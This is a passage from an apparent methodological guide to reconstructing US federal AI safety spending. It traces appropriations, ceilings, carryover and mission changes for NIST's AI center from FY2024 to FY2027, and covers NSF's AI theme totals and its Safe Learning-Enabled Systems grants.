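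The security framework may draw on the same money. The committee wants it to cover supply chain risk, model validation, data access and continuous monitoring. The committee introduces the task by praising NIST's AI work "through CAISI" but assigns it to NIST as a whole, so another part of the agency could do the work and pay for it. A coder should record the framework with no sum and note that its cost may come out of the center's $15 million.

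Adding the estimated cost of an unfunded task to the total would count the same dollars twice, because NIST would pay its staff for the work from an appropriation already in the reconstruction. The passages that assign such tasks are more useful for explaining why a budget line that appears to grow may buy less of the work it used to pay for.

A dollar amount also makes an item easier for Congress to track. The Senate Appropriations Committee's FY2027 *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which covers a different bill, defines a "program, project, and activity" as any item with a dollar amount in an appropriations act, a committee report or an explanatory statement. Agencies under that bill must list all such items in an operating plan, which becomes the baseline for later changes. The definition does not govern NIST, but if Congress applied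 it there, the center would qualify and the security framework would not. Congress could then monitor the framework's deadline but would have no baseline for its cost.

The deadlines are counted from enactment of the FY2027 act, and another stopgap would not trigger them. If the President signed a full-year act on 31 March 2027, the framework and the open-source guidance would be due on 27 September, three days before the fiscal year ends. Any delay would push some of the work, and probably some of its cost, into FY2028.

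### The Senate text and the final agreement

The House figure is only one chamber's proposal. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its own FY2027 bills on 12 November 2026, six months after the House report. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.1 billion in regular discretionary spending, compared with the House committee's $77.3 billion. The higher total gives the Senate more room for science, but it does not show what the center would receive. The statement's opening summary lists AI among several fields the committee supports at NIST, NSF and the weather agency, without giving an amount.

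The most important comparison for the reconstruction is between the House and Senate passages on NIST. A coder should enter the Senate's wording in its own row beside the House's and check whether any figure for the center is a floor or a ceiling, whether chip grants come out of it, and whether the Senate includes the tasks with 180-day deadlines. A Senate floor of $10 million would be worth more to the center than the House's ceiling of $15 million, because NIST could comply with the House text by spending very little.

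The final agreement determines what remains in effect from either text. Under the FY2026 statement, excerpted in the National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), the language of the House and Senate reports "carries the same weight" as the statement itself, and agencies should comply with it unless the statement or the act specifically provides otherwise. The statement repeats some directives for emphasis, but this does not cancel the others. The Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), a research advocacy group, applies this rule in its *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by treating earlier report language as still in effect.

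Directives in the House and Senate reports carry the same weight as those in the FY2026 statement, though neither the reports nor the statement has the force of law. A search of the statement alone would miss directives that appear only in House Report 119-272 or Senate Report 119-44. Establishing the final position for a year like FY2026 therefore requires reading the act, the statement and both reports.

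Negotiations can change the terms of funding as well as the amount. For the design of new telescopes in FY2026, the House committee proposed giving NSF "up to $30,000,000" and the Senate committee proposed $50 million. The final agreement gives "not less than $30,000,000" and adopts both committees' other directions, according to the National Academies excerpts. The House's maximum thus became a minimum. A coder who saw the same number in both documents and kept the House wording would record a minimum of zero instead of $30 million.

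Sometimes the two reports give different directions on a subject that the final statement doesn't address. If the directions are compatible, the agency should follow both. If they conflict, the general rule doesn't determine which one applies, and the agency will usually ask the committees what they want. The record sheet should then include both versions and list no final amount until the spend plan provides one.

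The rule can vary within a single package. The FY2026 law combined three appropriations bills. The energy and water part of the statement gives this standing only to a House report, while the Commerce, Justice and Science part names reports from both chambers. The difference matters for FY2027 because the Senate's November text is an explanatory statement attached to a draft bill. The committee had marked that draft as prepared for a markup, the meeting at which members amend and vote on a bill. If the final agreement gave weight only to House Report 119-652, directions that appeared only in the Senate text would not have this standing. Readers can check this on the first page of the agreement's section on Commerce, Justice and Science.

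Language restricting how agencies may move or withhold money is also at stake in these talks. In late 2026, the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group opposed to research cuts, wrote in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that this language remained unsettled.

### Directives under a full-year stopgap

The full-year stopgap for FY2025 (Public Law 119-4) had no joint statement, so Congress never adopted the reports that both appropriations committees had written on their own bills. The committees' FY2025 directives on AI are therefore evidence of what each chamber wanted, and the sums in them do not count as enacted amounts.

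It is less clear whether the previous year's directives still apply. A full-year stopgap generally keeps the conditions of the earlier acts, so a limit written into one of them carries over unless the new law changes it. The argument for carrying over is stronger for a table that an act made binding than for a sentence found only in an explanatory statement. An agency may follow the old sentence to keep the committees' goodwill, but the coder cannot assume that it did. This is another problem with Cummings's claim that $10 million for the center matches the "enacted" level for FY2025, because no joint statement set a figure for the center that year.

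Spend plans may not fill the gap, because the Senate committee's complaint about them covers both the Commerce Department and NSF. For FY2025, a coder should enter the binding account total, leave the directive sum blank, and look for the AI share in obligation records and the prior-year columns of later budget submissions.

FY2027 could end the same way. If Congress passed a full-year stopgap without adopting the House report, the 180-day deadlines would never begin, and NIST would have no agreed direction to use the center's money for chip grants. The $15 million ceiling would remain a House proposal, and the most recent agreed figure for the center would be the FY2026 ceiling of $10 million.

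## Worked example: NIST's AI center, fiscal years 2024 to 2027

Congress agreed on a figure for NIST's AI center for FY2024 and FY2026, and both times the figure was "up to $10 million". FY2025 has no agreed figure because Congress passed a full-year stopgap, and it has not finished its work on FY2027. A funding history of the center has to fill these gaps with requests, committee proposals and the amounts NIST reported afterward, and some of those amounts are inconsistent.

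### The first $10 million

The Commerce Department announced the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, at an international summit in the United Kingdom in November 2023, a month after FY2024 began. The President had sent Congress the FY2024 request in March 2023, and appropriators in both chambers had drafted their bills that summer, so neither the request nor the bills could include the institute.

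Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Maria Cantwell asked the leaders of the Senate subcommittee that funds NIST to add $10 million for the agency to the final agreement, in a letter dated 5 January 2024 (Office of Senator Young, 2024). They understood that NIST would use the money to hire experts in red-teaming and in evaluating what models can do, to form a joint research center on evaluation methods, and to support a consortium that would bring the results into industry. The letter is worth keeping as an early description of what the $10 million was meant to fund.

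The joint explanatory statement for FY2024 gave the institute up to $10 million, so the amount the senators had requested became a ceiling. Szakal (2024), in *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation, described the money as a reprogramming of NIST's existing research funds, not an addition to them. Those funds had just fallen from $890 million to $857 million, so NIST had to take money from other laboratory work to start the institute.

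NIST's research account grew from $953 million in FY2023 to $1,080 million in FY2024, but only because projects requested by members of Congress grew from $62.5 million to $222.8 million. The larger account and the new directive could easily give the false impression that Congress paid for the institute with new money. The source of the $10 million doesn't affect the strict count, which measures what goes to safety work, but it does matter to any claim that Congress increased NIST's research budget to pay for AI safety.

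Szakal used "up to $10M" on one slide and "$10.0 M" on another. The record sheet should list "up to $10 million" as the enacted figure and $10.0 million as NIST's plan in June 2024. Neither figure shows how much NIST had committed by the end of the year.

### Two requests without a figure

For FY2025, NIST asked to raise its AI funding from $35.0 million to $82.7 million and to add 44 positions to the 28 it had. NIST did not say how much of this $47.7 million increase was for the institute.

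In *House Report 118-582*, the House Appropriations Committee recommended $83.5 million less for NIST as a whole than the administration had requested. The full-year stopgap then made both committees' proposals moot. *NIST Budget Update*, a March 2026 presentation by Gates and Szakal, lists $857.2 million for NIST's own research in FY2025, the same as in FY2024, so any growth in AI work that year had to be funded with money from other work.

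NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* is even less helpful. The administration proposed cutting the laboratory programs by 17% from their FY2024 level and removing 556 positions. NIST named AI among the priorities it wanted to protect, but its justification for the research account gives no figure for AI and doesn't mention the center under either of the names it had used by then. A coder should leave the figure blank, because entering zero would mean that the administration had proposed to stop funding the center, and nothing in the submission supports that.

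Congress rejected most of the proposed cut. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees set out their own plans in *House Report 119-272* and *Senate Report 119-44*, and the final statement again capped funding for the center at $10 million. As in FY2024, the account total rose sharply while the money for NIST's own research fell, this time from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. Gates and Szakal wrote in March that NIST would protect its work on critical and emerging technologies, including AI, and spread the reduction across other areas.

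By April, some people were already describing the ceiling as a definite sum. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members urged appropriators to fund NIST's AI work for FY2027, described the FY2026 money as "$10 million allocated to" the center, but NIST uses a different figure.

### Eleven million under a ten-million ceiling

In its FY2027 submission, NIST puts the center's existing base at $11 million, $1 million more than the FY2026 ceiling. In budget documents, a base is the cost of continuing current work into the next year, so it includes an allowance for inflation. NIST's allowance for its AI line is about 1.7%, which would add about $0.2 million to the $10 million ceiling, so inflation explains only a small part of the difference.

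Rounding doesn't explain the rest, because *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June 2026 presentation, gives the starting figure to one decimal place, as $11.0 million. NIST may be counting staff or shared costs at the center that it pays for from the rest of its AI line. It may also read the ceiling as a limit only on expanding its AI efforts through the center, since the directive uses the verb "expand". Either would be possible because the ceiling has no legal force. But if the appropriations committees treat the center as a separate activity, an extra $1 million is well above the $500,000 increase that requires written notice.

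The FY2026 spend plan, due on 9 March 2026, should settle this. The timelines in both the March and June presentations show it as under review within the executive branch. If the June status was up to date, the plan was 14 weeks late at that point. Until it appears, the enacted ceiling of $10 million and NIST's base of $11 million should remain in separate columns.

### The series in one table

For FY2027, the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) sets a ceiling of $15 million, which is $12 million below the administration's request.

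| Fiscal year | Request | House | Senate | Enacted directive | NIST's later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None; the request came before the institute | None; the bill came before the institute | None in the committee's bill; four senators asked for $10 million | Up to $10 million | $10.0 million, from existing research funds |
| 2025 | No separate sum; part of a $47.7 million increase for AI | Wording to copy from House Report 118-582 | Wording to copy from the committee's FY2025 report | None; full-year stopgap | None for the center; $51.0 million for all NIST's AI work |
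| 2026 | No sum for the center or for AI | Wording to copy from House Report 119-272 | Wording to copy from Senate Report 119-44 | Up to $10 million | $11 million |
| 2027 | $27 million, or $28 million in the June presentation | Up to $15 million, including chip grants | Wording to copy from the committee's November 2026 statement | None as of 7 December 2026 | None yet |

Five of the House and Senate cells contain a document's name instead of a sum. A coder completing the series should copy the committee's exact wording on the center into those cells, including any ceiling or floor. For FY2025 and FY2026, this would show what each chamber wanted but would not change the enacted column.

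The House committee's other choices help explain its lower figure for FY2027. Gates and Szakal's June comparison puts the committee's total for NIST's own research at $725.4 million, only $3.8 million below the request. But the committee also wants quantum research to get at least $90 million, its FY2026 level, while the administration requested $62 million. That $28 million increase, combined with the slightly lower total, leaves other programs with about $32 million less than the administration wanted. Holding the center to $15 million would account for at least $12 million of that difference.

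### Money carried from one year to the next

NIST gives the center's $11 million only in prose, so anyone tracing the money has to use the next larger figure, the AI line. The FY2027 submission gives that figure for three years.

| NIST's AI line | FY2025, actual | FY2026, enacted or planned | FY2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | $51.000 million | $56.000 million | $73.000 million |
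| Obligations | $38.182 million | $69.998 million | $73.000 million |
| Positions | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| Full-time equivalents (staff time in full working years) | 67 | 82 | 111 |

This series should begin in FY2025 and should not be joined to the $35.0 million base in the FY2025 submission. That base had 28 positions, or $1.25 million per position. The $51.0 million that NIST later reported for FY2025 had 81 positions, or about $630,000 each. NIST restructured its budget between the two submissions, and the jump most likely occurred because it moved existing staff and projects into the new AI line. A chart running from $35.0 million to $51.0 million would show 46% growth, and there is no way to tell how much of that was actual growth.

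In FY2025, NIST committed far less on AI than Congress had appropriated for it. The unspent part helps explain why planned obligations for FY2026 are larger than that year's appropriation:

- $51.000 million appropriated in FY2025, less $38.182 million obligated, leaves $12.818 million.
- Adding the $56.000 million appropriated in FY2026 gives $68.818 million.
- NIST planned to obligate $69.998 million, which is $1.180 million more.

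The calculation leaves out several sources of money that appear in the figures for the whole research account. NIST began FY2025 with $51.231 million left over from earlier years. It then received $857.159 million in appropriations, $5.800 million in transfers from other agencies, and $10.776 million in recoveries and refunds. A recovery is money that becomes available again when an agency cancels an earlier commitment or finds that it cost less than expected. NIST obligated $843.921 million during the year and had $81.045 million left to carry into FY2026.

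Subtracting the account's obligations from its appropriation alone would have given $13.238 million. The other $67.807 million came from the old balance, transfers, recoveries and refunds. The AI line's missing $1.180 million is probably a small part of that $67.807 million. Some of the missing amount may come from a $4.3 million transfer for IT modernization, which could be Technology Modernization Fund money for the center.

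The same calculation gives similar shortfalls for the neighboring lines, $1.861 million for quantum research and $1.242 million for biotechnology, so the AI line's gap is not unusual. NIST could also have moved some carryover between programs. The submission divides the account's carryover among programs for FY2026 but does not give each program's balance at the start of FY2025, so the $1.180 million cannot be traced further.

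An unusually large share of the AI money went uncommitted. Obligations on the AI line in FY2025 equaled 75% of its appropriation, compared with 98% for the account as a whole. The AI line received 6% of the account's appropriation that year but accounted for $13.998 million, or 17%, of the carryover.

Delays in grants and contracts may explain the difference. Empty posts don't explain it, because NIST filled 67 working years from 81 AI positions, or 83%, the same rate as for the whole account. The FY2025 appropriation overstates what NIST committed to AI that year by nearly $13 million.

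NIST's actual FY2026 obligations may differ from its plan by just as much. The plan requires NIST to increase its AI obligations by 83% in one year, but the President did not sign the appropriations act until late January, and the spend plan was apparently still under review in June. If NIST falls short again, the unobligated remainder will carry over into FY2027. The FY2027 column assumes no carryover, but this is a common convention in budget requests, not a forecast.

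The carryover affects how large the FY2027 request looks. The appropriation for AI would rise from $56 million to $73 million, or 30%, while planned obligations would rise from $70.0 million to $73.0 million, or 4%. Both percentages come from the same table, so a writer could make the request look generous or stingy by choosing between them. A report on the request should use the appropriations, because Congress decides those, and mention the carryover beside them.

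NIST's AI appropriations for FY2025 and FY2026 total $107.0 million, and its obligations would total $108.2 million if it carried out its plan. Adding the FY2025 appropriation to the FY2026 obligations gives $121.0 million, which counts the carried-over money twice.

None of this shows how much of the $13.998 million belonged to the center. The carryover on the AI line is larger than the center's annual base, so the center's actual commitments in FY2026 could be well above $11 million or below it. The center's row should therefore have no carryover figure.

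### Two official totals for fiscal year 2027

NIST's submission adds $16 million to the center's $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. In their June presentation, Gates and Szakal show the center growing from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The request did not change between the two documents. The submission lists $73 million for all of NIST's AI work, and the presentation's $17.0 million increase leads to the same total.

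The two documents measure the increase from different starting points. NIST begins with the $56.000 million that Congress enacted for AI in FY2026. It adds $0.947 million for higher pay, health insurance and other costs, which brings the FY2027 base to $56.947 million. The increase can then be calculated in two ways:

- from the enacted level, $73.000 million − $56.000 million = $17.000 million;
- from the base, $73.000 million − $56.947 million = $16.053 million.

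In the submission, NIST counts only the $16.053 million as new work and assigns it to the center. The extra $1 million in the June figure almost certainly comes from assigning the center the full $17.0 million, including the inflation adjustment. That adjustment covers the entire AI line, most of which is outside the center. A share proportional to the center's size would be about $0.2 million, bringing its total to at most $27.2 million.

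So $27 million is the better figure for the request, and it also comes from the formal document that NIST sent to Congress. The $28 million belongs in the notes. Presenting the two as a range would wrongly imply that NIST was unsure what it had asked for, and treating the June figure as a later, larger request would also be a mistake.

Growth rates depend on the same choice. The center's increase is 146% of its base using the submission's figures and 155% using the presentation's. The AI line's increase is 28% from the base and 30% from the enacted level. Comparisons with other agencies should start from the enacted level because agencies calculate their inflation adjustments differently.

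### What the increase would buy

The request for the center is the only program increase in NIST's FY2027 budget. The administration proposed cutting most other laboratory work, including quantum research by 32% and biotechnology by 35% from their base levels. The AI line would grow from 6.6% to 10% of NIST's own research funding.

NIST divides the new money into $11 million for rapid testing of AI systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models. The $11 million for testing equals the center's existing base, so the two are easy to confuse.

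The increase would also pay for 34 new positions, including five AI research scientists, five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. NIST expects to fill the positions gradually, so it budgets for 25 full-time equivalents and $3.7 million in pay in FY2027. In later years, once all the positions are filled all year, pay would total about $4.9 million at the same salaries. Less than a quarter of the first year's increase would go to salaries, and the rest would go to benefits, contracts, computing, equipment and other costs listed in NIST's object-class tables.

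NIST measures the result in published reports on rapid tests and evaluations of advanced models:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Reports without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Dividing $16.053 million by the four extra reports in 2027 gives about $4 million a report. This is a poor measure of value, since the money would also pay for testing that leads to no public report and for equipment that lasts several years. A short note on one model would also count the same as a long study of several. But the number of reports is the only measure of output that NIST attached to the request, so Congress would presumably use it to judge the center's performance.

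In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing. If it doesn't resume, it will miss even the target of four reports that NIST set for FY2027 assuming no funding increase. The AP story also makes the $5 million part of the request harder to justify, because publication is one of the two purposes of that money.

A center that has stopped publishing may still be testing. It could be giving its results privately to other agencies or to the companies whose models it examines, and some findings about chemical or cyber threats would be unsafe to release. The government would then still be paying for safety work, although NIST's performance measure would show none. Alternatively, the work may have slowed, which would leave more money uncommitted at the end of the year. A budget request cannot show which of these has happened, but obligation records will eventually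 help.

The request should keep its codes in the meantime, because they depend on what NIST asked Congress to fund. The strict total is $22 million, which consists of the center's base and the $11 million for testing. The $5 million stays at level 3. A note on the record sheet should give the date of the news report and warn readers that the planned number of reports is not evidence of work done.

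FedScoop's October story about a chemistry risk test does not contradict the Associated Press, because the data company Scale published the test through a partnership with the center. The submission has no rule for whether a partner's publication meets NIST's measure, so anyone counting reports would have to decide.

### Whether it is one series

NIST's AI center appears as the "AI Safety Institute" in documents for FY2024 and FY2025 and as the "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" in those for FY2026 and FY2027. The name CAISSI appeared in the press only after NIST had written its FY2027 request, so the FY2028 request may use a name that is not in any earlier one. A coder should give the center one fixed identifier in the spreadsheet and record the name used in each document in a separate column.

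The change of mission is harder to deal with. In its FY2025 submission, NIST said the institute would "build the science necessary for safe development and responsible use of AI". It would evaluate dangerous capabilities and find ways to reduce them, encourage advances in red-teaming, and support watermarking AI-generated content so that others can identify it. In the FY2027 submission, NIST says that expanding the center is meant to speed up AI innovation, spread American AI worldwide and achieve dominance over foreign competitors. The center's tasks now include analyzing advanced Chinese models and assessing AI progress in the United States and abroad.

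There is a good case for treating the center as one continuous line anyway. It has stayed in the same agency and account, and Congress gave it the same ceiling under both names. Its main work has changed much less than the reasons given for it. The four senators expected the first $10 million to pay for experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation, and the FY2027 staffing list includes evaluation scientists and specialists in offensive cyber operations. Breaking the series at each new name would wrongly suggest that federal safety testing ended in 2025.

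The argument against using a single line is that it hides a change in what the money is for. An evaluation of a Chinese model might test for dangerous capabilities or compare the model's performance with that of American models, and only the first is safety work. Reducing dangerous capabilities was an explicit task in FY2025, while the FY2027 text is mostly about finding threats and measuring performance. The method also changed, with grants making up $14.0 million of the FY2025 increase but less than $1 million of the FY2027 increase. A reader who saw funding rise from $10 million to $27 million under the heading "AI safety" would reasonably think the government planned to do nearly three times as much of the same work.

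As its performance measure for FY2025, NIST proposed to count benchmarks evaluated on new AI testbeds, starting with three in the first year and reaching 12 by 2029. For FY2027, it counts published reports. Neither measure covers both periods, so nobody can use them to check whether the amount of safety work went up or down.

The mission may change again. In June 2026, the House Science Committee took up the bill to write the center into law and added research on explainability and interpretability by voice vote. It also added a task for the center to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems carry out AI research themselves. Both additions are closer to the institute's original purpose than to the aims in the FY2027 request. Neither would provide funding, but if they became law, a coder would have stronger grounds for placing the center's whole budget at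 level 1.

On balance, it is better to keep one series and label it "NIST's AI center" rather than "AI safety". The center's testing work makes the series continuous enough to be useful, and the label doesn't imply that the center's other work is AI safety. The strict count can then include only the amounts from each year that meet the coding rule. The series should show a visible break at the 2025 change of name and mission, and another at the 2026 change once an official document explains it.

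The choice greatly affects the apparent trend. Measured as one body, the center would grow by 170%, from the FY2024 ceiling of $10 million to the $27 million requested for FY2027. Leaving out the $5 million at level 3 reduces the growth to 120%. Under the House ceiling, growth would be at most 50%. All of these increases are proposals, but Congress has agreed to the same $10 million ceiling for both FY2024 and FY2026.

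## The National Science Foundation: what directorate requests show

NSF funds far more AI research than NIST does but has no equivalent of NIST's AI center. NSF's safety research consists mostly of individual grants to university researchers, and staff choose them from proposals that arrive during the year. NSF can't list those grants when it writes its budget request, so the request describes fields of research and gives totals for broad themes.

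### One account, many directorates

Most of NSF's money comes in one account, Research and Related Activities, which received $7,176.5 million of the agency's $8,750 million from Congress for FY2026. NSF divides this account mainly among directorates, each covering a group of disciplines. A House Science Committee (2024) hearing charter lists seven. The most important for AI are Computer and Information Science and Engineering, the computing directorate, and Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, the technology directorate, which Congress created in 2022 to move research into practical use. Another directorate, STEM Education, has its own account, which received $938.3 million for FY2026.

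The appropriations act does not divide the research account among the directorates, but the FY2026 explanatory statement limits how NSF may do so. Under the statement, as quoted in COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026), NSF is to "equitably distribute funding" and not cut any directorate by more than 5% from its FY2024 enacted level. This limit is nonbinding, like other directives, and hard to apply because directorates don't have enacted levels. The nearest substitute is NSF's plan for FY2024.

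That plan gives the computing directorate about $989 million, if NSF counts the whole directorate as information technology research, as it appears to. A 5% cut would leave about $940 million, slightly more than the $932.7 million NSF planned for the directorate in FY2025. NSF could stop funding AI safety research entirely and still comply with the limit, as long as the directorate's total stayed high enough.

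NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists only "TBD" for each directorate's FY2026 funding, although it is dated 3 April 2026, 25 days after the FY2026 spend plans were due. A coder can therefore enter the account totals for FY2026 but has to leave the directorates and the AI total blank.

### The AI total and its parts

NSF reports AI as an agency-wide theme. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* chapter of its FY2026 request divides the AI total by directorate.

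| Part of NSF | FY2024 plan ($ million) | FY2026 request ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 342.18 | 284.54 |
| Mathematical and physical sciences | 73.07 | 90.07 |
| Engineering | 77.80 | 83.19 |
| Technology | 72.23 | 72.23 |
| Biology | 20.00 | 50.00 |
| STEM Education | 35.00 | 35.00 |
| Geosciences, including polar programs | 1.95 | 24.20 |
| Social, behavioral and economic sciences | 12.42 | 15.00 |
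| Integrative activities | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | 635.65 | 655.23 |

The computing and technology directorates together account for 54% of the FY2026 request. Much of the growth elsewhere is in biology and geosciences, where AI is more likely to be a research tool than the subject of the research.

For FY2027, NSF gives only an agency-wide total for AI, which is again $655.23 million. The totals for quantum science and biotechnology also match the previous year's request exactly, so NSF probably reused its earlier figures. But the split among directorates must differ, because NSF plans to close the social sciences directorate in FY2027 and would have to move that directorate's $15 million for AI elsewhere. The FY2027 cells for individual directorates should therefore stay blank.

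The same request puts AI funding in the FY2025 plan at $965.18 million, 52% more than in FY2024, although Congress appropriated the same amount for the research account in both years. NSF may have moved money into AI, or it may have started to count more of its existing grants as AI, and the chapter doesn't explain which. The FY2026 request compares $655.23 million with FY2024 and shows a 3.1% increase, while the FY2027 request compares the same amount with the higher FY2025 figure and shows a 32.1% cut.

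### Safety in the text but not in the tables

NSF's language on safety has changed more than its funding figures. NSF said in the overview of its *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025) that its $655.23 million would "advance the frontiers of trustworthy AI". The AI chapter listed "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making" and software engineering for reliable AI programs among about a dozen research topics.

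In the FY2027 request, NSF dropped "trustworthy" from its descriptions of the AI theme, but its list of topics now includes "interpretability, control and robustness of AI-based decision-making". This phrase is closer to the vocabulary of AI safety research than the wording it replaced. The engineering directorate also plans to support "safe and secure AI-enabled systems" for uses such as healthcare, robotics and transportation.

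None of these passages has a dollar amount attached, so neither request provides an AI safety figure. The passages on interpretability, control and robustness belong at level 2, which brings NSF's whole AI theme into the broad count. That makes the broad figure for the FY2027 request $655.23 million, which is nine times NIST's entire AI request and includes classroom AI tools and AI for mineral exploration. Any broad total for the federal government will depend heavily on this figure.

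The overview's opening claim about trustworthy AI does not justify coding the whole sum as level 1, because NSF applied the phrase to all of its AI research, including work on perception and reasoning in particular industries. Other passages produce false matches. The technology directorate's "AI Test Beds", for example, are meant to speed up the design, evaluation and deployment of AI products, and NSF does not mention using them to test for harmful behavior.

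### Awards counted under several themes

According to a footnote to the AI table in both requests, the funding "may have overlap with other topics and programs". For example, a grant to design quantum devices with AI could appear under both AI and quantum science. Such overlap may grow because NSF plans new investments in work that combines the two fields.

The computing directorate's figures for FY2026 show that the overlap is real. NSF's *Summary Tables* list its requested funding under six themes:

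- AI, $284.54 million;
- advanced wireless, $29.56 million;
- quantum science, $18.11 million;
- advanced manufacturing, $14.57 million;
- microelectronics, $12.60 million;
- biotechnology, $2.19 million.

The amounts for the six themes add up to $361.57 million. But the same tables list $346.27 million for the directorate's information technology research, which is also its entire budget in the FY2027 request. If that was its entire budget in the FY2026 request as well, NSF counted at least $15.30 million more than once. The true overlap is probably larger, since the directorate also funds work outside these themes.

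The AI total can still be right, because NSF may count a grant only once within AI. But a coder should never add the AI theme to another theme, because the same grant may be counted in both.

The AI theme also seems to cover an unusually large part of the computing directorate. AI was about 35% of the directorate's funding in FY2024 and would have been 82% under the FY2026 request. NSF may have intended to concentrate that heavily on AI, or it may have counted general computing research as AI.

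The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which collects computing budgets from across the government, gives a lower figure for NSF. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*, which draws on NITRD's reports, puts NSF's AI-focused research at $400 million for FY2024, compared with $635.65 million in NSF's own table. Part of the gap probably arises because NITRD reports some AI-related work, including cybersecurity research, under other headings. Either series could go into the broad count, but switching between them partway through would create a false rise or fall of more than $200 million.

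The same money can also appear in two agencies' totals. NSF leads the National AI Research Institutes, a group of university centers that other agencies help to fund. According to NITRD, the institutes received $118.5 million in FY2023, of which $64.4 million came from NSF. The Agriculture Department's research institute gave $40 million and NIST gave $4.7 million. Adding the institutes' full budget to NIST's AI spending would count NIST's $4.7 million twice.

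### Tracing Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

When the request includes no safety figure, a coder can work up to a total from a solicitation, the notice in which NSF invites proposals. The clearest case is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program that the computing directorate ran with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine learning component, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot.

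NSF's 2023 solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, qualifies the program for level 1. It covers systems that competently pursue unintended objectives as well as those that make mistakes. NSF excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy, which is very close to the test for separating safety from capability research. It also excluded work on defending systems against attackers, so a coder who counts that kind of robustness has to look for it in other programs.

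NSF planned to spend $20 million, $10 million in each of FY2023 and FY2024. Each round could support up to five projects of at most $800,000 and up to four of at most $1.5 million. Those limits add up to $10 million, so NSF would spend the full amount only if it funded all nine projects at the maximum.

The first round was slightly larger. On 31 October 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. A Harvard team would seek mathematical assurances that generative AI behaves as intended, and researchers at the University of Virginia would stress-test the software of self-driving vehicles. Many of the other projects concern robots, vehicles or power systems. All the projects meet the coding rule, but a reader interested only in the most advanced general-purpose models would count a much smaller sum.

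For the second round, the coder should enter $10 million as a planned amount, then replace it with the total from NSF's award records. The $20 million also includes private money if NSF counted Open Philanthropy's $5 million grant toward it.

#### Whether the program had its own line

NSF does not name the program in the AI chapter of its FY2026 or FY2027 request. The agency posted the program's solicitation on 27 February 2023, almost five months into FY2023, so the FY2023 request came too early to give a reliable figure.

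The best place to check is the table of funding by program at the back of the FY2026 request. If the program has its own row, the coder can compare NSF's figure with the sum of the awards. If it doesn't, the money is included in a larger computing line. NSF left this table out of the contents of its FY2027 request, which makes small programs harder to follow from year to year.

#### From solicitation to annual total

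The solicitation gives the planned sum, deadlines and scope. In this case, NSF also told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES:", so searching the award records for that prefix should find most of the grants. The coder then adds up the amounts by the fiscal year in which NSF committed them and compares the totals with the planned sum.

The number of records will probably not match the number of projects. The 11 projects in the first round have 18 places for universities or their research institutes, and NSF lets partners submit linked proposals separately, so one project can produce two or three awards. The dollar total will still be correct if the coder includes every partner's award and doesn't assign the full project cost to each.

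Transferred grants are a more serious problem. GrantEngine, a commercial grant listing site, lists award 2612141, which provides up to $400,000 to test safety methods on small autonomous cars. The description acknowledges the partnership with Open Philanthropy. NSF award numbers normally begin with the last two digits of the proposal year, so this one seems to date from 2026, two years after the program's last deadline. NSF may have moved an existing grant because its lead researcher changed universities. If so, adding the full value of both awards would count the remaining money twice, so the coder should check the original award in NSF's records.

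The year of the first round also needs checking, because NSF labeled it FY2023 but announced it a month after that year ended. Money in the research account remains available for two years, so NSF could have signed some of the grants in October 2023. If it signed all of them then, and the second round cost the planned $10 million, the program would have obligated $20.9 million in FY2024 and nothing in FY2023.

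#### Why the annual figures jump

NSF planned to make these awards as standard grants, which it normally commits in full at the start. Researchers then spend the money over three or four years. The table assumes that NSF committed the first round in FY2023 and $10 million in FY2024, and that researchers spend each round evenly over the following four years.

| $ million | FY2023 | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 | FY2028 |
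|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's obligations | 10.9 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Research under way | 0 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

Obligations fall to zero in FY2025, just as research activity peaks. The strict count should still use obligations, for consistency with other agencies, with a note that the work continues. Spreading each grant evenly over its length better reflects research activity, but the result is an estimate and belongs in a separate column.

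NSF may still have funded AI safety in FY2025 despite the zero for this program, because researchers can also propose safety projects in its general computing competitions. Those grants carry no common prefix, so finding them requires searching award descriptions by keyword and judging whether each project counts as AI safety. The total for the named program is therefore best treated as a minimum for NSF.

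### Comparing years through cuts and reorganizations

The administration's FY2027 request would cut NSF's discretionary funding, which Congress sets each year, to $3,963 million, 55% below the FY2026 level. NSF also reports a total of $4,863 million, which includes $900 million in proposed mandatory funding for an Antarctic research ship. The smaller figure is the right one for comparisons because the ship has nothing to do with AI.

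The proposed cuts are uneven. Compared with the FY2025 plan, computing would fall by 63%, technology by 43% and the AI theme by 32%. AI's share of NSF's discretionary budget would rise from 11% to 17%. New awards of all kinds would fall by 61%, from 7,400 to 2,900, so even a field with smaller cuts might have fewer openings for new safety projects.

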